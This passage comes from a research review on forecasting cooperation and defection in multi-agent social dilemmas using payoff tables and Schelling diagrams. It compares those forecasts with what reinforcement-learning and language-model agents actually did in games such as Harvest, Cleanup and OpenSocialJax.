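Suppose the cooperators' average return has a standard deviation of 4 between episodes, and the analyst runs 32 episodes per assignment. Each assignment's average then has a standard error of about 0.7. If it makes no difference who cooperates, the standard deviation of the ten averages should also be about 0.7. If that standard deviation is 2 instead, the variance is eight times what chance would produce, well above the ratio of about 1.9 needed for significance at the 5% level. Comparing only the highest and lowest averages would be misleading, because they would typically differ by about 2.2 even if all ten assignments were equally good.

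The effect of the map can be mistaken for the effect of an agent's position. In OpenSocialJax's five-model arena, for example, Guo and colleagues rotated the models' seats between seeds, but the map and hidden rules also changed with each seed.

The analyst can choose the remedy by looking at individual returns. With two cooperators in the orchard of fast and slow agents, a fast cooperator earns 7 and a slow one 6, whoever the other cooperator is, so the analyst needs separate roles. With three cooperators in the two groves, the same agent earns 9, 5 or 2 depending on who the other two are, so the analyst needs to record its neighbours. An analyst who looks only at averages can miss this. With only one cooperator in the groves, the averages for cooperators and defectors stay the same wherever that agent is, even though its neighbours earn 6 and the other defectors earn 4.

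A spread larger than sampling error doesn't always change the forecast. The analyst should also compare cooperating with defecting for each agent separately, holding the others' policies fixed. If, at each x, the better choice is the same for every agent and every assignment, the ordinary diagram still gives the right equilibria, although its payoffs may be wrong for individual agents.

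## Comparing forecasts with reinforcement-learning agents trained together

An analyst can test whether an empirical game predicts anything by writing down a forecast, then training agents together and checking what they do. In the main studies that allow a comparison with reinforcement-learning agents, the researchers published no forecast before training. They built their payoff tables during or after it, mostly to classify a game as a social dilemma. Their results still show where a table agrees with what agents learned, but an analyst who already knows the outcome can pick the equilibrium that fits it.

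### A fair test

A fair test takes that choice away:

1. Fix the payoff table, the assumed learning dynamics and the rule for classifying outcomes, then date the written forecast. The policies in the table must come from other training groups.
2. Train fresh agents together from many seeds, using the algorithm, network and number of episodes that the forecast names.
3. Freeze each trained group, run new episodes and classify the result by the rule from step 1.
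4. Score the forecast and a simple baseline on the same runs.
5. Repeat the test in other games, including some where the baseline is likely to be wrong.

The Brier score is one suitable measure. For each possible outcome, it squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for a run is the sum of these squares, so lower is better. The forecast for the constructed orchard gave 67% to universal defection, 23% to universal cooperation and 10% to anything else. If 13 of 20 runs end in defection, five in cooperation and two in something else, its average score is 0.51. That is better than the 0.70 scored by a baseline that always predicts defection with certainty and the 0.67 scored by one that gives each outcome a probability of one third.

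If all 20 runs end in defection, the forecast scores 0.17 and the cynical baseline scores a perfect 0. Losing to this baseline is a real risk for the method, because selfish learners do badly in most of the standard games, and predicting that requires no simulation. The number of seeds also matters. With five seeds, a common number in this literature, every run will end in defection about 14% of the time even if the orchard forecast is exactly right.

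### Four measures of the outcome

The classification in step 3 needs something to measure. Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can describe a group with mixed incentives, and defined four. For N agents with returns R₁ to R_N in an episode of T steps, averaged over episodes, they are:

- **Efficiency**, ΣRᵢ / T, the reward the whole group earns per step.
- **Equality**, 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣRᵢ), which is 1 if all agents earn the same and 1/N if one agent earns everything.
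- **Sustainability**, the average step at which an agent collects its rewards, averaged over agents.
- **Peace**, (NT − steps that agents spend timed out) / T, the average number of agents in play.

For example, if two agents earn 30 and 10, equality is 0.75. In an episode of 1,000 steps, sustainability is about 500 for a group that picks apples at a steady rate throughout, and about 100 for a group that strips the orchard at a steady rate in the first 200 steps.

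Sustainability comes closest to measuring depletion, but it records when agents ate apples, not how many they left. A group that picked steadily and took the last apple on the last step would also score about 500, so a forecast of depletion still needs a count of the remaining apples. Equality and sustainability are undefined if nobody earns anything, which does happen in Cleanup.

### Two prisoner's dilemmas that agents learned differently

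Leibo and colleagues filled in their payoff matrices by recombining frozen policies from pairs that had trained separately. In Gathering, where players can remove each other with a beam, most of the resulting social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed was present because a player that removes its rival has the apples to itself. Fear was present because two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone, while a peaceful player with an aggressive rival never does. Wolfpack, the hunting game, produced prisoner's dilemmas, chicken and stag hunts.

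Larger networks made agents defect more in Gathering, by firing more often, but cooperate more in Wolfpack, by hunting together more often. In each game, the extra capacity helped agents learn the harder behaviour. A forecaster who knew only that both games were prisoner's dilemmas might instead expect a more capable learner to defect more in both, since it should be better at finding the dominant choice.

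A payoff table contains only finished policies, so it leaves out the difficulty of learning to defect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent in Gathering picks 50 apples per episode if it never fires. Firing regularly takes up time in which it could have picked 10 apples, but removing its rival lets it pick an extra 40 apples multiplied by its hit rate. A trained defector that hits 80% of the time gets 50 − 10 + 32 = 72 apples, so the table shows a large gain from defecting. A beginner that hits 10% of the time gets only 44, a result the table omits, and so it learns to fire less. Firing increases an agent's total only when its hit rate is above 25%, and an agent that never reaches that rate will look like a cooperator however long it is trained.

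Besides network size, two other properties of the learners affected how much they defected, and neither appears in a table of total returns. In both games, agents that discounted the future less defected more readily, and agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that more experience of a rival helps an agent dodge the beam more than it helps the agent aim.

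An analyst could separately measure how hard each policy is to learn by training a new agent against frozen co-players and counting the episodes it needs. If defection takes ten times as long to learn as cooperation, a forecast for a short training run should probably lean towards cooperation even when defection is dominant.

### Conflict and depletion in the twelve-agent commons

Perolat and colleagues followed agents through thousands of episodes of Harvest, so their results show how much the timing of a forecast can matter. They don't describe recombining frozen policies. The payoffs in their diagrams of firing and non-firing agents seem to come from agents that had already trained in the mixtures shown.

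In the diagram for 500 episodes, non-firing agents lowered everyone's returns. In the diagram for 3,000 episodes, Perolat and colleagues found that firing was dominant, so the only equilibrium had all twelve agents firing. However, the group earned the most with seven non-firing agents and five firing ones. On the usual reading, the later diagram shows a social dilemma in which agents fight too much.

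In the main experiment, where every agent had the beam, training went through three stages. At first the agents moved at random and picked the apples they came across. They soon stopped firing because it brought no benefit, and apples stayed plentiful until about episode 900. By then the agents had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. From about episode 1,500 they discovered that, when apples were very scarce, removing a rival left more for themselves. They then learned to fire even when apples were less scarce. Efficiency and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above their original levels.

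| Stage of training | Use of the beam | Apples |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about episode 900 | Rare | Plentiful |
| About 900 to 1,500 | Rare | Gone about halfway through the episode |
| After about 1,500 | Increasingly common | Last the whole episode |
| Late training, no beam available | Impossible | Often gone before the end |

Removing harvesters caused the recovery. If each agent is hit once for every 50 steps it plays and then sits out for 25, an average of eight of the twelve agents are in play. The agents still in play can each harvest as much as they like with less risk to the trees.

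A forecast of conflict is therefore not enough to predict depletion. Peaceful agents kept the orchard healthy early on but ruined it a few hundred episodes later, while the agents that fought preserved it. The orchard collapsed at episode 900 because the peaceful agents harvested faster. They still did not fire, so their choice in the diagram stayed the same even though their policy had become much more destructive.

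The order of events also fits the invented hit-rate example. An agent that fires gives up the apples it could have picked in the meantime. It gives up many in a full orchard and almost none in a bare one, so an agent that aims poorly has a reason to practise only once the apples have run out.

Hughes and colleagues found a similar gap between conflict and depletion using a fining beam, which takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. They gave agents an extra penalty for earning less than others, a simple model of envy. Even one such agent in a group of five could make the harvest sustainable by fining agents that took too much. The apples survived, but the group lost a great deal of its reward to fines. This outcome would count as poor in a forecast scored on efficiency but as a success in one scored on remaining apples.

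### Cleanup and Harvest with ordinary learners

Hughes and colleagues also trained ordinary selfish agents in Cleanup and Harvest, and these agents failed to reach good outcomes in either game. To draw their diagrams, Hughes and colleagues had forced agents to be cooperators or defectors by changing the rules, for instance by removing some agents' ability to clean. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports that they trained groups with different numbers of cooperators and defectors. The payoffs therefore describe agents that had adapted to a particular mixture, and agents that could choose freely might have behaved differently in the same mixture.

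In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) note that in Schelling diagrams of both games, even exploited cooperators earn more than agents do when more of the group defects, so all agents would benefit from learning to cooperate. Yet standard agents struggle to learn to do so.

The failure isn't necessarily evidence against the diagrams. In the constructed orchard, a cooperator with two cooperating co-players earns 7, more than the 5 everyone earns under universal defection, but those payoffs come from different mixtures of cooperators and defectors. An agent that learns only from its own reward can't move the whole group from one mixture to the other, so it responds to the difference between the 7 it earns by cooperating and the 8 it would earn by defecting.

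SocialJax, which Guo and colleagues released in 2025 and published in revised form in 2026, allows a wider comparison because it includes a Schelling diagram and training results for each of nine games. The diagrams come from recombining frozen policies, and the returns below come from joint training.

| Game | Main motive to defect | Return, individual rewards | Return, common reward | Individual as share of common |
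|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open map | Fear | 67 | 420 | 16% |
| Harvest, two entrances per room | Fear | 69 | 342 | 20% |
| Harvest, one entrance per room | Fear | 71 | 338 | 21% |
| Gift Refinement | Fear | 105 | 505 | 21% |
| Coins | Fear | 39 | 164 | 24% |
| Mushrooms | Fear | 232 | 398 | 58% |
| Cleanup | Greed | 0 | 970 | 0% |
| Coop Mining | Greed | 446 | 726 | 61% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Greed | 144 | 227 | 63% |

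If the diagrams predicted behaviour, games with fear alone should end in nearly full cooperation or nearly none, like a stag hunt, and games with greed alone should end in partial cooperation, like chicken. Seven of the nine games, all but Mushrooms and Cleanup, fit this pattern fairly well. In Coop Mining, for example, an agent can mine iron alone for 1 point or join others to mine gold for 8 points each, and selfish agents still earned 61% of what agents with a common reward did.

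The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the defectors in each diagram are the agents that had trained together on individual rewards. When everyone defects, the simulation runs those same agents again, so the left end of the diagram has to match the training result. A fair test would need defectors that didn't come from that training.

The layouts of Harvest give a more informative comparison. On the open map, a single defector badly damages everyone's returns because it takes the last apple from patch after patch. When the apples are split between two rooms with one entrance each, it takes more than one defector to do this, since a defector that has emptied one room must find its way into the other. This difference did not help purely selfish agents, which had returns of about 70 on both maps. But when Guo and colleagues had agents exchange rewards so that each valued a co-player's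 apple a quarter as much as its own, the return was 191 with the closed rooms and still only 70 on the open map. The diagrams therefore seem to capture something about how fragile cooperation is, even though the difference between them did not show up in the returns of fully selfish agents.

Guo and colleagues report that in Coins an agent does better to cooperate with a cooperator than to defect, but this result looks doubtful. Either player can pick up any coin for 1 point, but the other player loses 2 if the coin was of its colour. Agents with individual rewards collected about 101 coins of their own colour. Each coin of the wrong colour lowers the combined return by 1, so their return of 39 implies about 62 of those, or 163 coins altogether. Agents with a common reward collected 164. Selfish agents were evidently no slower, so a selfish agent playing against a cooperator should end up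 with more than half the coins. Elsewhere the paper also lists Coins as a prisoner's dilemma, which would require defection to score higher against a cooperator. Perhaps the frozen defectors played badly with an unfamiliar partner.

Cleanup shows the most striking mismatch between forecast and outcome. Greed without fear normally means that some agent will clean, but selfish agents in SocialJax earned nothing. Guo and colleagues found that apples grow only if at least three agents clean, so a lone cleaner gets no reward and has no reason to continue. All the agents can therefore keep defecting even though they gain nothing by it.

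The SocialJax agents may also have lacked the skill to escape an outcome in which none of them cleaned. For *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained seven selfish agents in another version of Cleanup, using the same family of learning algorithm. Each agent had first learned to clean and harvest alone in an easier version, where a little cleaning always produced some apples. In the recording the paper describes, three of the seven cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left to eat when apples appeared, and returned to clean when the apples stopped growing. A prediction of some cleaning, based on a greed-shaped Schelling diagram, would therefore have been correct for these agents but not for those in SocialJax. The two versions of Cleanup also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison.

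### When agents miss the better outcome

*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that comes closer to testing a payoff table. Two agents share a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. Agents that enter the stag's cell together get 25 each, an agent that enters it alone gets −1, and an agent that reaches a plant gets 2. An agent stops moving once it has received any reward, so each episode amounts to one decision between hunting and foraging.

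Yasir and colleagues made eight variants of a stag hunt by fixing or randomising where the agents start, where the stag starts and how it moves, and trained five pairs of agents on each. In five variants, the agents learned to hunt together at least some of the time. In the other three, they almost always foraged, even when the researchers tried other training settings and trained for twelve times as long.

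The agents could learn to hunt in those three variants. Yasir and colleagues took away the reward for foraging, added a small penalty for every step, and trained new agents under these rules. When they restored the original rules, the agents went on hunting often enough to earn much more than foragers. The researchers then froze hunters and foragers and recombined them over 5,000 episodes per pairing. The row player's payoffs were:

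| Variant | Both hunt | Hunts alone | Forages while the other hunts | Both forage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and stag start in fixed places | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 |
| Agents start at random, stag fixed | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 |
| Both start at random | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 |

The stag moved at random in all three variants. Each table is a stag hunt, with one equilibrium where both agents hunt and another where both forage.

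Hunting is both the payoff-dominant and, by the usual definition, the risk-dominant equilibrium in these tables, although Yasir and colleagues describe foraging as risk-dominant. Against a partner equally likely to hunt or forage, hunting earns between about 4.4 and 7.9, and foraging earns about 2. Hunting is the better choice if the partner hunts more than roughly 10% to 19% of the time, depending on the variant and the player. A forecaster who applied either criterion to these tables would have predicted hunting in all three variants and been wrong each time.

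A forecaster who used replicator dynamics and measured the starting point might have done better. Untrained agents wander, and two of them rarely enter the cell of a randomly moving stag at the same time. If an agent's partner almost never hunts successfully, the group starts below even a 10% tipping point, and foraging is the right prediction. In four of the five successful variants, the stag instead walked towards the nearest agent, which probably made joint captures common enough for the agents to learn from them.

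This also casts some doubt on the researchers' explanation that more complexity leads to worse outcomes. Agents learned to hunt when both the stag's starting place and its movement were random, but not when only its movement was. The number of random settings evidently does not reliably predict whether agents learn to hunt. How often untrained agents reach the reward by chance may be a better predictor.

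The outcome of the mushroom game that Willis and colleagues studied is harder to explain by starting points. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 points split equally among all agents, or 0.4 each in a group of five. Eating red gives an agent more points immediately, but eating either kind makes more of it grow. An agent that eats green mushrooms therefore benefits later, when its co-players eat the new ones.

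Willis and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram by recombining frozen policies over 225 episodes. They found that an agent is generally better off with the policy that eats more of the mushrooms that benefit others. Yet five agents trained together from scratch ate almost only red mushrooms. This wasn't an equilibrium even of the two-policy table, since each agent would have gained by switching. Under replicator dynamics, the group would have moved towards cooperation from almost any starting mixture.

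The agents probably failed to learn the better policy because the benefit of eating a green mushroom arrives many steps later, when another agent eats, and the learning algorithm did not connect the two events. They did learn it when Willis and colleagues started with one agent and added the others one at a time. A lone agent gets the full 2 points from a green mushroom, so it learns to prefer green and can keep that habit as the group grows.

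### Learning rules and training histories

Stag-hunt experiments by Shcherbinin and colleagues showed that the learning rule can change the outcome even when the payoffs stay the same. Their opponent-aware rule adds two terms to an ordinary policy gradient. One accounts for how an agent's behaviour affects its own future learning, and the other for how it affects its partner's. Agents cooperated as often with only the partner term as with both, but with only the own-learning term they cooperated no more often than with ordinary policy gradients. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the agents take account of their partners' learning.

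Training history can also change the payoffs. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, placed 448 cooperators and 192 defectors on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators produce a resource that both types consume, and crowding lowers everyone's payoff. The agents learn only where to move and can't change type, so the experiment doesn't test any forecast of defection. After training, Zhang and Zhao froze the policies and recombined some with different partners, using ten seeds.

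The measure of clustering was the variance in the number of cooperators per patch divided by the mean. This ratio is about 1 for random placement. Cooperators that had trained alongside learning defectors had a clustering of 7.9 with those defectors and 11.0 with defectors that moved at random, so the trained defectors partly broke up the clusters. But the same defector policies could strengthen clustering if the cooperators had a different training history.

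This is a problem for an empirical game, which assumes that replacing a cooperator with a defector has a definite average effect. In this experiment, the effect depended on which cooperators the defector met, even though they all had the same label and the same rewards. An analyst can test for this dependence by drawing each curve several times, with policies from different training groups. If the curves cross in different places, the forecast should include the range of crossing points.

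Learning also made the group worse off. When only the cooperators learned, they crowded around the richest patches, and the total payoff was 20% lower than with random movement. As in Harvest, the agents got better at serving themselves but earned less as a group.

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* measures the payoffs of pricing agents that first train by Q-learning and then keep learning during the measurement. A move in that game is a starting policy together with a way of updating it. This removes one of the main differences between a payoff table and joint training, but each entry requires its own joint training run, and the table is no longer a forecast from frozen policies.

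### How much reward agents must share

A developer who expects the agents to deplete the orchard may want to know how strong the incentive is. Willis and colleagues measure this by letting agents exchange part of their rewards. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own return and splits the rest equally among the others, so agent i ends up with

R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' returns).

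At s = 1 the agents are fully selfish, and at s = 1/n they all receive the same amount. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate whatever the others do. A high level means that a little sharing is enough to make every agent prefer cooperation.

Calculating the self-interest level for a two-policy table takes only arithmetic. In the constructed orchard, an agent that starts to cooperate while the other four defect loses 3, and each of the others gains 1. If each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others, the change in the cooperator's own reward is −3s + (1 − s) = 1 − 4s, which is positive only if s is below 1/4. If one co-player already cooperates, s must be below 1/2, and if two do, below about 0.71. If three or four do, the agent prefers to cooperate without any sharing. The self-interest level is therefore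 1/4, because the first cooperator needs the most sharing. Each agent would have to give away slightly more than three quarters of every apple, which is close to the 80% it gives away under equal division.

Willis and colleagues did not calculate the level from a table, for two reasons. Cooperation comes in degrees in a game like Harvest, and agents that share rewards may learn policies that neither column of the old table contains. So they trained agents together, as follows:

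1. Train one selfish agent, then add others one at a time until the group is complete.
2. Introduce a little reward exchange and continue training the same agents.
3. Increase the exchange in stages, down to equal division.
4. Find the value of s with the highest average group return over five seeds.
5. Take the largest s whose return is not significantly worse.

The test is demanding because the agents start out selfish. If a group that has already learned to strip the orchard becomes cooperative at some value of s, selfish behaviour is probably no longer stable at that value.

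Willis and colleagues estimated a level between 0.29 and 0.33 for a seven-agent version of Harvest. The group's return rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29, where an agent keeps 29% of each apple and every co-player gets about 12%. For Cleanup, they estimated a level between 0.25 and 0.29. The return at 0.29 was worse than at 0.25 with a p-value of 0.06, which was significant under their threshold of 0.1. With the more usual threshold of 0.05, the estimate would have been one step higher.

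The level of sharing needed also depends on the agents' earlier training. When Willis and colleagues trained groups of agents that had previously only played alone, the groups learned to cooperate even with slightly less sharing than the estimated level, though more slowly. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues looked for the least sharing that gave at least 95% of the best return. For Cleanup, they found the same amount as Willis and colleagues, with each agent valuing a co-player's reward half as much as its own. For Harvest on the open map, agents needed a fully common reward, whereas in Willis and colleagues' version they only needed to value a co-player's apple at 40% of their own.

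The procedure does not help a developer who wants an answer before joint training. With seven agents, it has 16 stages of 9,000 episodes for each seed, and the fully selfish stage already shows what the developer wanted to predict. But it could be useful for checking forecasts. An analyst could calculate a self-interest level from a table of frozen policies, record it, and then compare it with the level that joint training produces. This would test the size of the incentives in the table as well as their direction.

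The selfish stage of the same experiment could provide an even better test. Groups of two to four agents kept Harvest productive in all five seeds, while groups of five to seven ate all the apples. The baseline that selfish agents always deplete a shared resource is wrong for the three smaller groups, so a payoff table could predict better. Willis and colleagues drew a diagram only for seven agents, in which defecting always earned a higher reward. Nobody has yet drawn diagrams for groups of two to six, using policies from other training groups, to see whether they change between four agents and five. Each of the larger groups started with policies from the next smaller one, so a fair test would also train every group from scratch.

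## Comparing forecasts with language-model agents

Reinforcement-learning agents change their behaviour through training, which updates their weights. A language-model agent's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed, because it depends on everything in the agent's context, including instructions, records of other agents' actions and any saved notes. So two copies of the same model can start an episode alike and end it behaving very differently.

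A payoff table can still be meaningful when agents adapt during an episode. A policy may depend on everything an agent has observed, so a model together with its prompt and memory system still counts as one policy. Returns averaged over whole episodes include the effects of any adaptation. But an agent with no assigned role may start an episode behaving like the table's cooperators and end it behaving like the defectors, in which case no single row describes it.

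### What the OpenSocialJax diagrams imply

OpenSocialJax, the October 2026 version of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules, allows a rough comparison between a diagram and later behaviour. In each five-trial episode, Guo and colleagues let each agent keep a record of the rules it had discovered, a summary of each earlier trial and a short list of lessons it had written for itself. Agents couldn't talk to one another or see one another's scores.

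To make the Schelling diagrams, Guo and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna play every agent in a prompted role. They ran every number of cooperators from zero to five, with three seeds for each. In OpenHarvest, defectors earned more than cooperators for every number of cooperating co-players. In OpenCleanup, there was greed but no fear. Apples grow there only if somebody cleans, so a lone cooperator earned more than it would have by defecting.

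Guo and colleagues published no forecasts, but these results imply two. Defection is dominant in OpenHarvest, so the only equilibrium is for every agent to defect. The diagram shows returns rather than the number of apples left, but a forecaster would reasonably expect no apples to remain.

In OpenCleanup, greed without fear rules out both universal defection and universal cooperation, as in chicken, so there must be an equilibrium somewhere in between. The forecast is therefore that some agents will clean and others will live off their work. (Strictly, it concerns cooperators and defectors, and defectors were free to clean too.)

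### Eight models without roles

Guo and colleagues then ran eight models in teams of five copies, using the same three seeds and no role prompts. In OpenHarvest, no model kept the orchard alive for a full trial. The GPT models and the five open-source models stripped it early every time and didn't improve with experience. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept it alive much longer, especially in the second trial. From the third trial on, however, almost all of their agents noted that holding back wasn't worthwhile because the others took the apples anyway.

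Claude Opus 5.5 also earned the most, about 13.5 points per agent compared with 8.9 for GPT-6-Luna. Restraint explains only part of this gap. Apples in OpenHarvest are worth different amounts at different stages of ripeness, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.84 points per apple to GPT-6-Luna's 0.66. Dividing returns by these averages gives roughly 16 apples per agent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13.5 for GPT-6-Luna. Claude's agents picked somewhat more apples, but they gained more from picking them at the right time.

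The forecast and the cynical baseline, which assumes that selfish agents always ruin a shared resource, both correctly predicted depletion for all eight models. OpenCleanup distinguishes them better because the baseline would predict a dirty river and no apples, whereas teams of all eight models had apples to eat in later trials.

To measure how evenly the agents shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculated the effective number of cleaners, 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the waste cleared. It is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if a single agent does everything. If one agent does 60% of the work and the others 10% each, it is 2.5. This number fell over the trials for nearly every model, as we would expect from the forecast. The exception was Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model, whose agents were still learning to use the cleaning tools.

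In teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, total cleaning and returns both stayed high, so the agents were probably dividing the labour. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned noticeably less in later trials and earned less. (GLM-5.3-Flash was in between, with slightly less cleaning and lower returns.) The decline in those four is harder to reconcile with an equilibrium, because if too few agents are cleaning, one of the others should gain by going back to the river.

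The agents' notes suggest why that didn't happen. In one GPT-6-Luna team, an agent ate 39 apples in the second trial without going near the river, and concluded that concentrating on the orchard had worked. A teammate had cleared 49 cells of waste in the same trial and eaten nothing. Each agent sees how many apples it gets but not how many of them grew because somebody cleaned, so it may never learn that the team needs another cleaner. An equilibrium forecast assumes that agents find the switches that would benefit them, and five trials may be too few for that.

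### Claude Opus 5.5 among four other models

Guo and colleagues also put five models in the same game: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and the open-source models Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. Claude earned far less than it had when playing only with copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's.

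In OpenHarvest, Claude Opus 5.5 gave up its restraint, and its return fell to the level of the other models. In one run it noted that "Apples held back mostly go to others". In another it fired its beam once or twice at the agent doing most of the stripping, but that agent kept going. The mixed team emptied the orchard as fast as teams of the other models did.

Both results agree with the diagrams. The one agent that showed restraint stopped doing so in the game where defection was dominant, and one agent kept cleaning for the others in the game where there was only greed. The OpenCleanup diagram couldn't have identified Claude Opus 5.5 as the cleaner, because the same model played every agent. A table with a separate role for each model would need 2⁵ = 32 profiles instead of six.

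This agreement is weak evidence that the method can forecast. Guo and colleagues drew the diagrams to verify that their games were social dilemmas, and they didn't specify in advance what would count as a correct prediction. Seven of the eight models don't appear in the diagrams. The most important returns also come from only three agents each, one per seed. The absence of fear in OpenCleanup depends on the return of a lone cooperator, and the presence of greed depends on the return of a lone defector. The five trials in each episode add less evidence than they seem to, because they share a map, a set of hidden rules and the agents' notes.

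Averaging the trials also hides changes between them. In the first OpenCleanup trial, GPT-6-Luna agents without roles spent about a third of their steps testing tools, and a team took 67 steps on average to clear its first waste. In later trials, those figures fell to 4% and 14 steps. Cleaning is presumably much less worthwhile for an agent that hasn't found a working tool. With more seeds, an analyst could draw a separate diagram for each trial and see whether the curves cross in different places as the agents gain experience.

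### Strategies that models write in advance

An analyst can avoid changes of this kind by having a model write its entire strategy before play begins. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, did this for a prisoner's dilemma repeated 1,000 times, with R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each for every combination of model and prompt style, and had ChatGPT-4o translate them into code. The programs react to an opponent's moves using rules that a person can read beforehand.

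These are the average payoffs per round for ChatGPT-4o's strategies with the plainest prompt:

| Row player's strategy | Against cooperative | Against neutral | Against aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 3.00 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| Neutral | 2.99 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| Aggressive | 2.09 | 2.26 | 1.81 |

A single round is a prisoner's dilemma, but choosing between an aggressive and a cooperative strategy for the whole match is a stag hunt. Cooperative strategies mostly copied the opponent's last move, so an aggressive player couldn't exploit them for long. The only remaining reason to choose an aggressive strategy is fear that the opponent will choose one.

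To forecast how a population would develop, Willis and colleagues simulated groups of 12 players. After each round of matches, they replaced a randomly chosen player with a copy of another, picked with probability proportional to its total payoff, until only one attitude was left. Everyone ended up aggressive in 14% of runs that started with four players of each attitude, and in 66% of runs that started with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players.

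That 66% is almost exactly the aggressive players' initial share, and the table's payoffs explain why. An aggressive player in the second group meets seven aggressive opponents, two cooperative and two neutral, and averages (7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26)/11 ≈ 1.94. A cooperative player averages (8 × 1.55 + 3.00 + 2 × 2.99)/11, which is also about 1.94. The group therefore started at a tipping point, and chance decided the outcome.

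The style of the prompt changed this forecast. Of the runs from the second starting group, 49% ended in aggression when ChatGPT-4o had to criticise and rewrite each strategy, compared with 35% when the prompt described the dilemma as a story, such as a trade negotiation. Flipping a tenth of all moves at random, to imitate mistakes, raised the figure for the story prompt to 60%. Willis and colleagues did not compare any of these forecasts with a population of live agents.

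*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to groups of up to 256 agents. Three newer models wrote 9,216 strategies for three games: a public goods game, a game in which the group must reach a threshold, and a game with a common-pool resource that regrows. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs.

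| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Threshold | 57% | 23% |
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 15% |

Welfare here runs from 0%, the worst total the group could earn, to 100%, the best. A developer who tested the common-pool game with four agents would have expected the resource to survive, but with 64 agents selfish strategies took over and welfare collapsed. Copying successful users was only one cause. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mix of strategies, but in groups of 64 they reached only about 50% even when every strategy was meant to serve the group. Willis and colleagues present their results as a guide to risks and to differences between models, not as precise predictions.

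### Forecasting which models will spread

Players in an empirical game can also choose which model to use. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treated six models as the policies and matched them in every combination, three times each, in four social dilemmas. They told each model to maximise its own points. They then repeated the matches with mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile, such as playing the same partner repeatedly, handing the decision to a mediator or signing a contract with side payments.

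Payoffs below are on a scale where 0 is what players get when everyone defects and 1 is what they get when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, starting from equal shares of the six models.

| Mechanism | Equal shares of all models | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
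| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected, as expected from the payoffs. The forecasts in the last column imply that competition between models would increase cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues calculated how the shares would change if users moved to models that earned more, but no users actually moved, and the payoffs came from only three repeats of each match.

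Changing partners affected the average payoff as much as the choice of mechanism did. When agents met a new co-player every round and could see its record, the average payoff was 0.23 to 0.32, compared with 0.59 for repeated play with the same partner. A table measured with fixed pairs would overstate cooperation when agents keep meeting strangers.

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* also measured payoffs for language-model agents, which set prices for two competing firms. Its payoff table covers six variants of the agent and averages 40 runs for each pair of variants. With payoffs rounded to two decimal places, the game has at least two equilibria. In one, both firms earn 0.31, not far below the monopoly profit of 0.34. In another, they earn 0.23, barely above the competitive profit of 0.22. Whether such agents would end up colluding depends on which variants the firms start with.

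*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a forecast because it measured mixed groups as well as groups of identical agents. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total is below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. When p is below one half, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. Yet at every p above zero, four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player, an equal share of the target, and the fifth contributed more.

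Here the equilibrium forecast fails because the agents adapt too little. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which of two strategies had the higher expected payoff at a given risk, but then contributed the same amount as before. A forecaster therefore can't use a model's answer about which strategy is best in place of measurements of how it plays.

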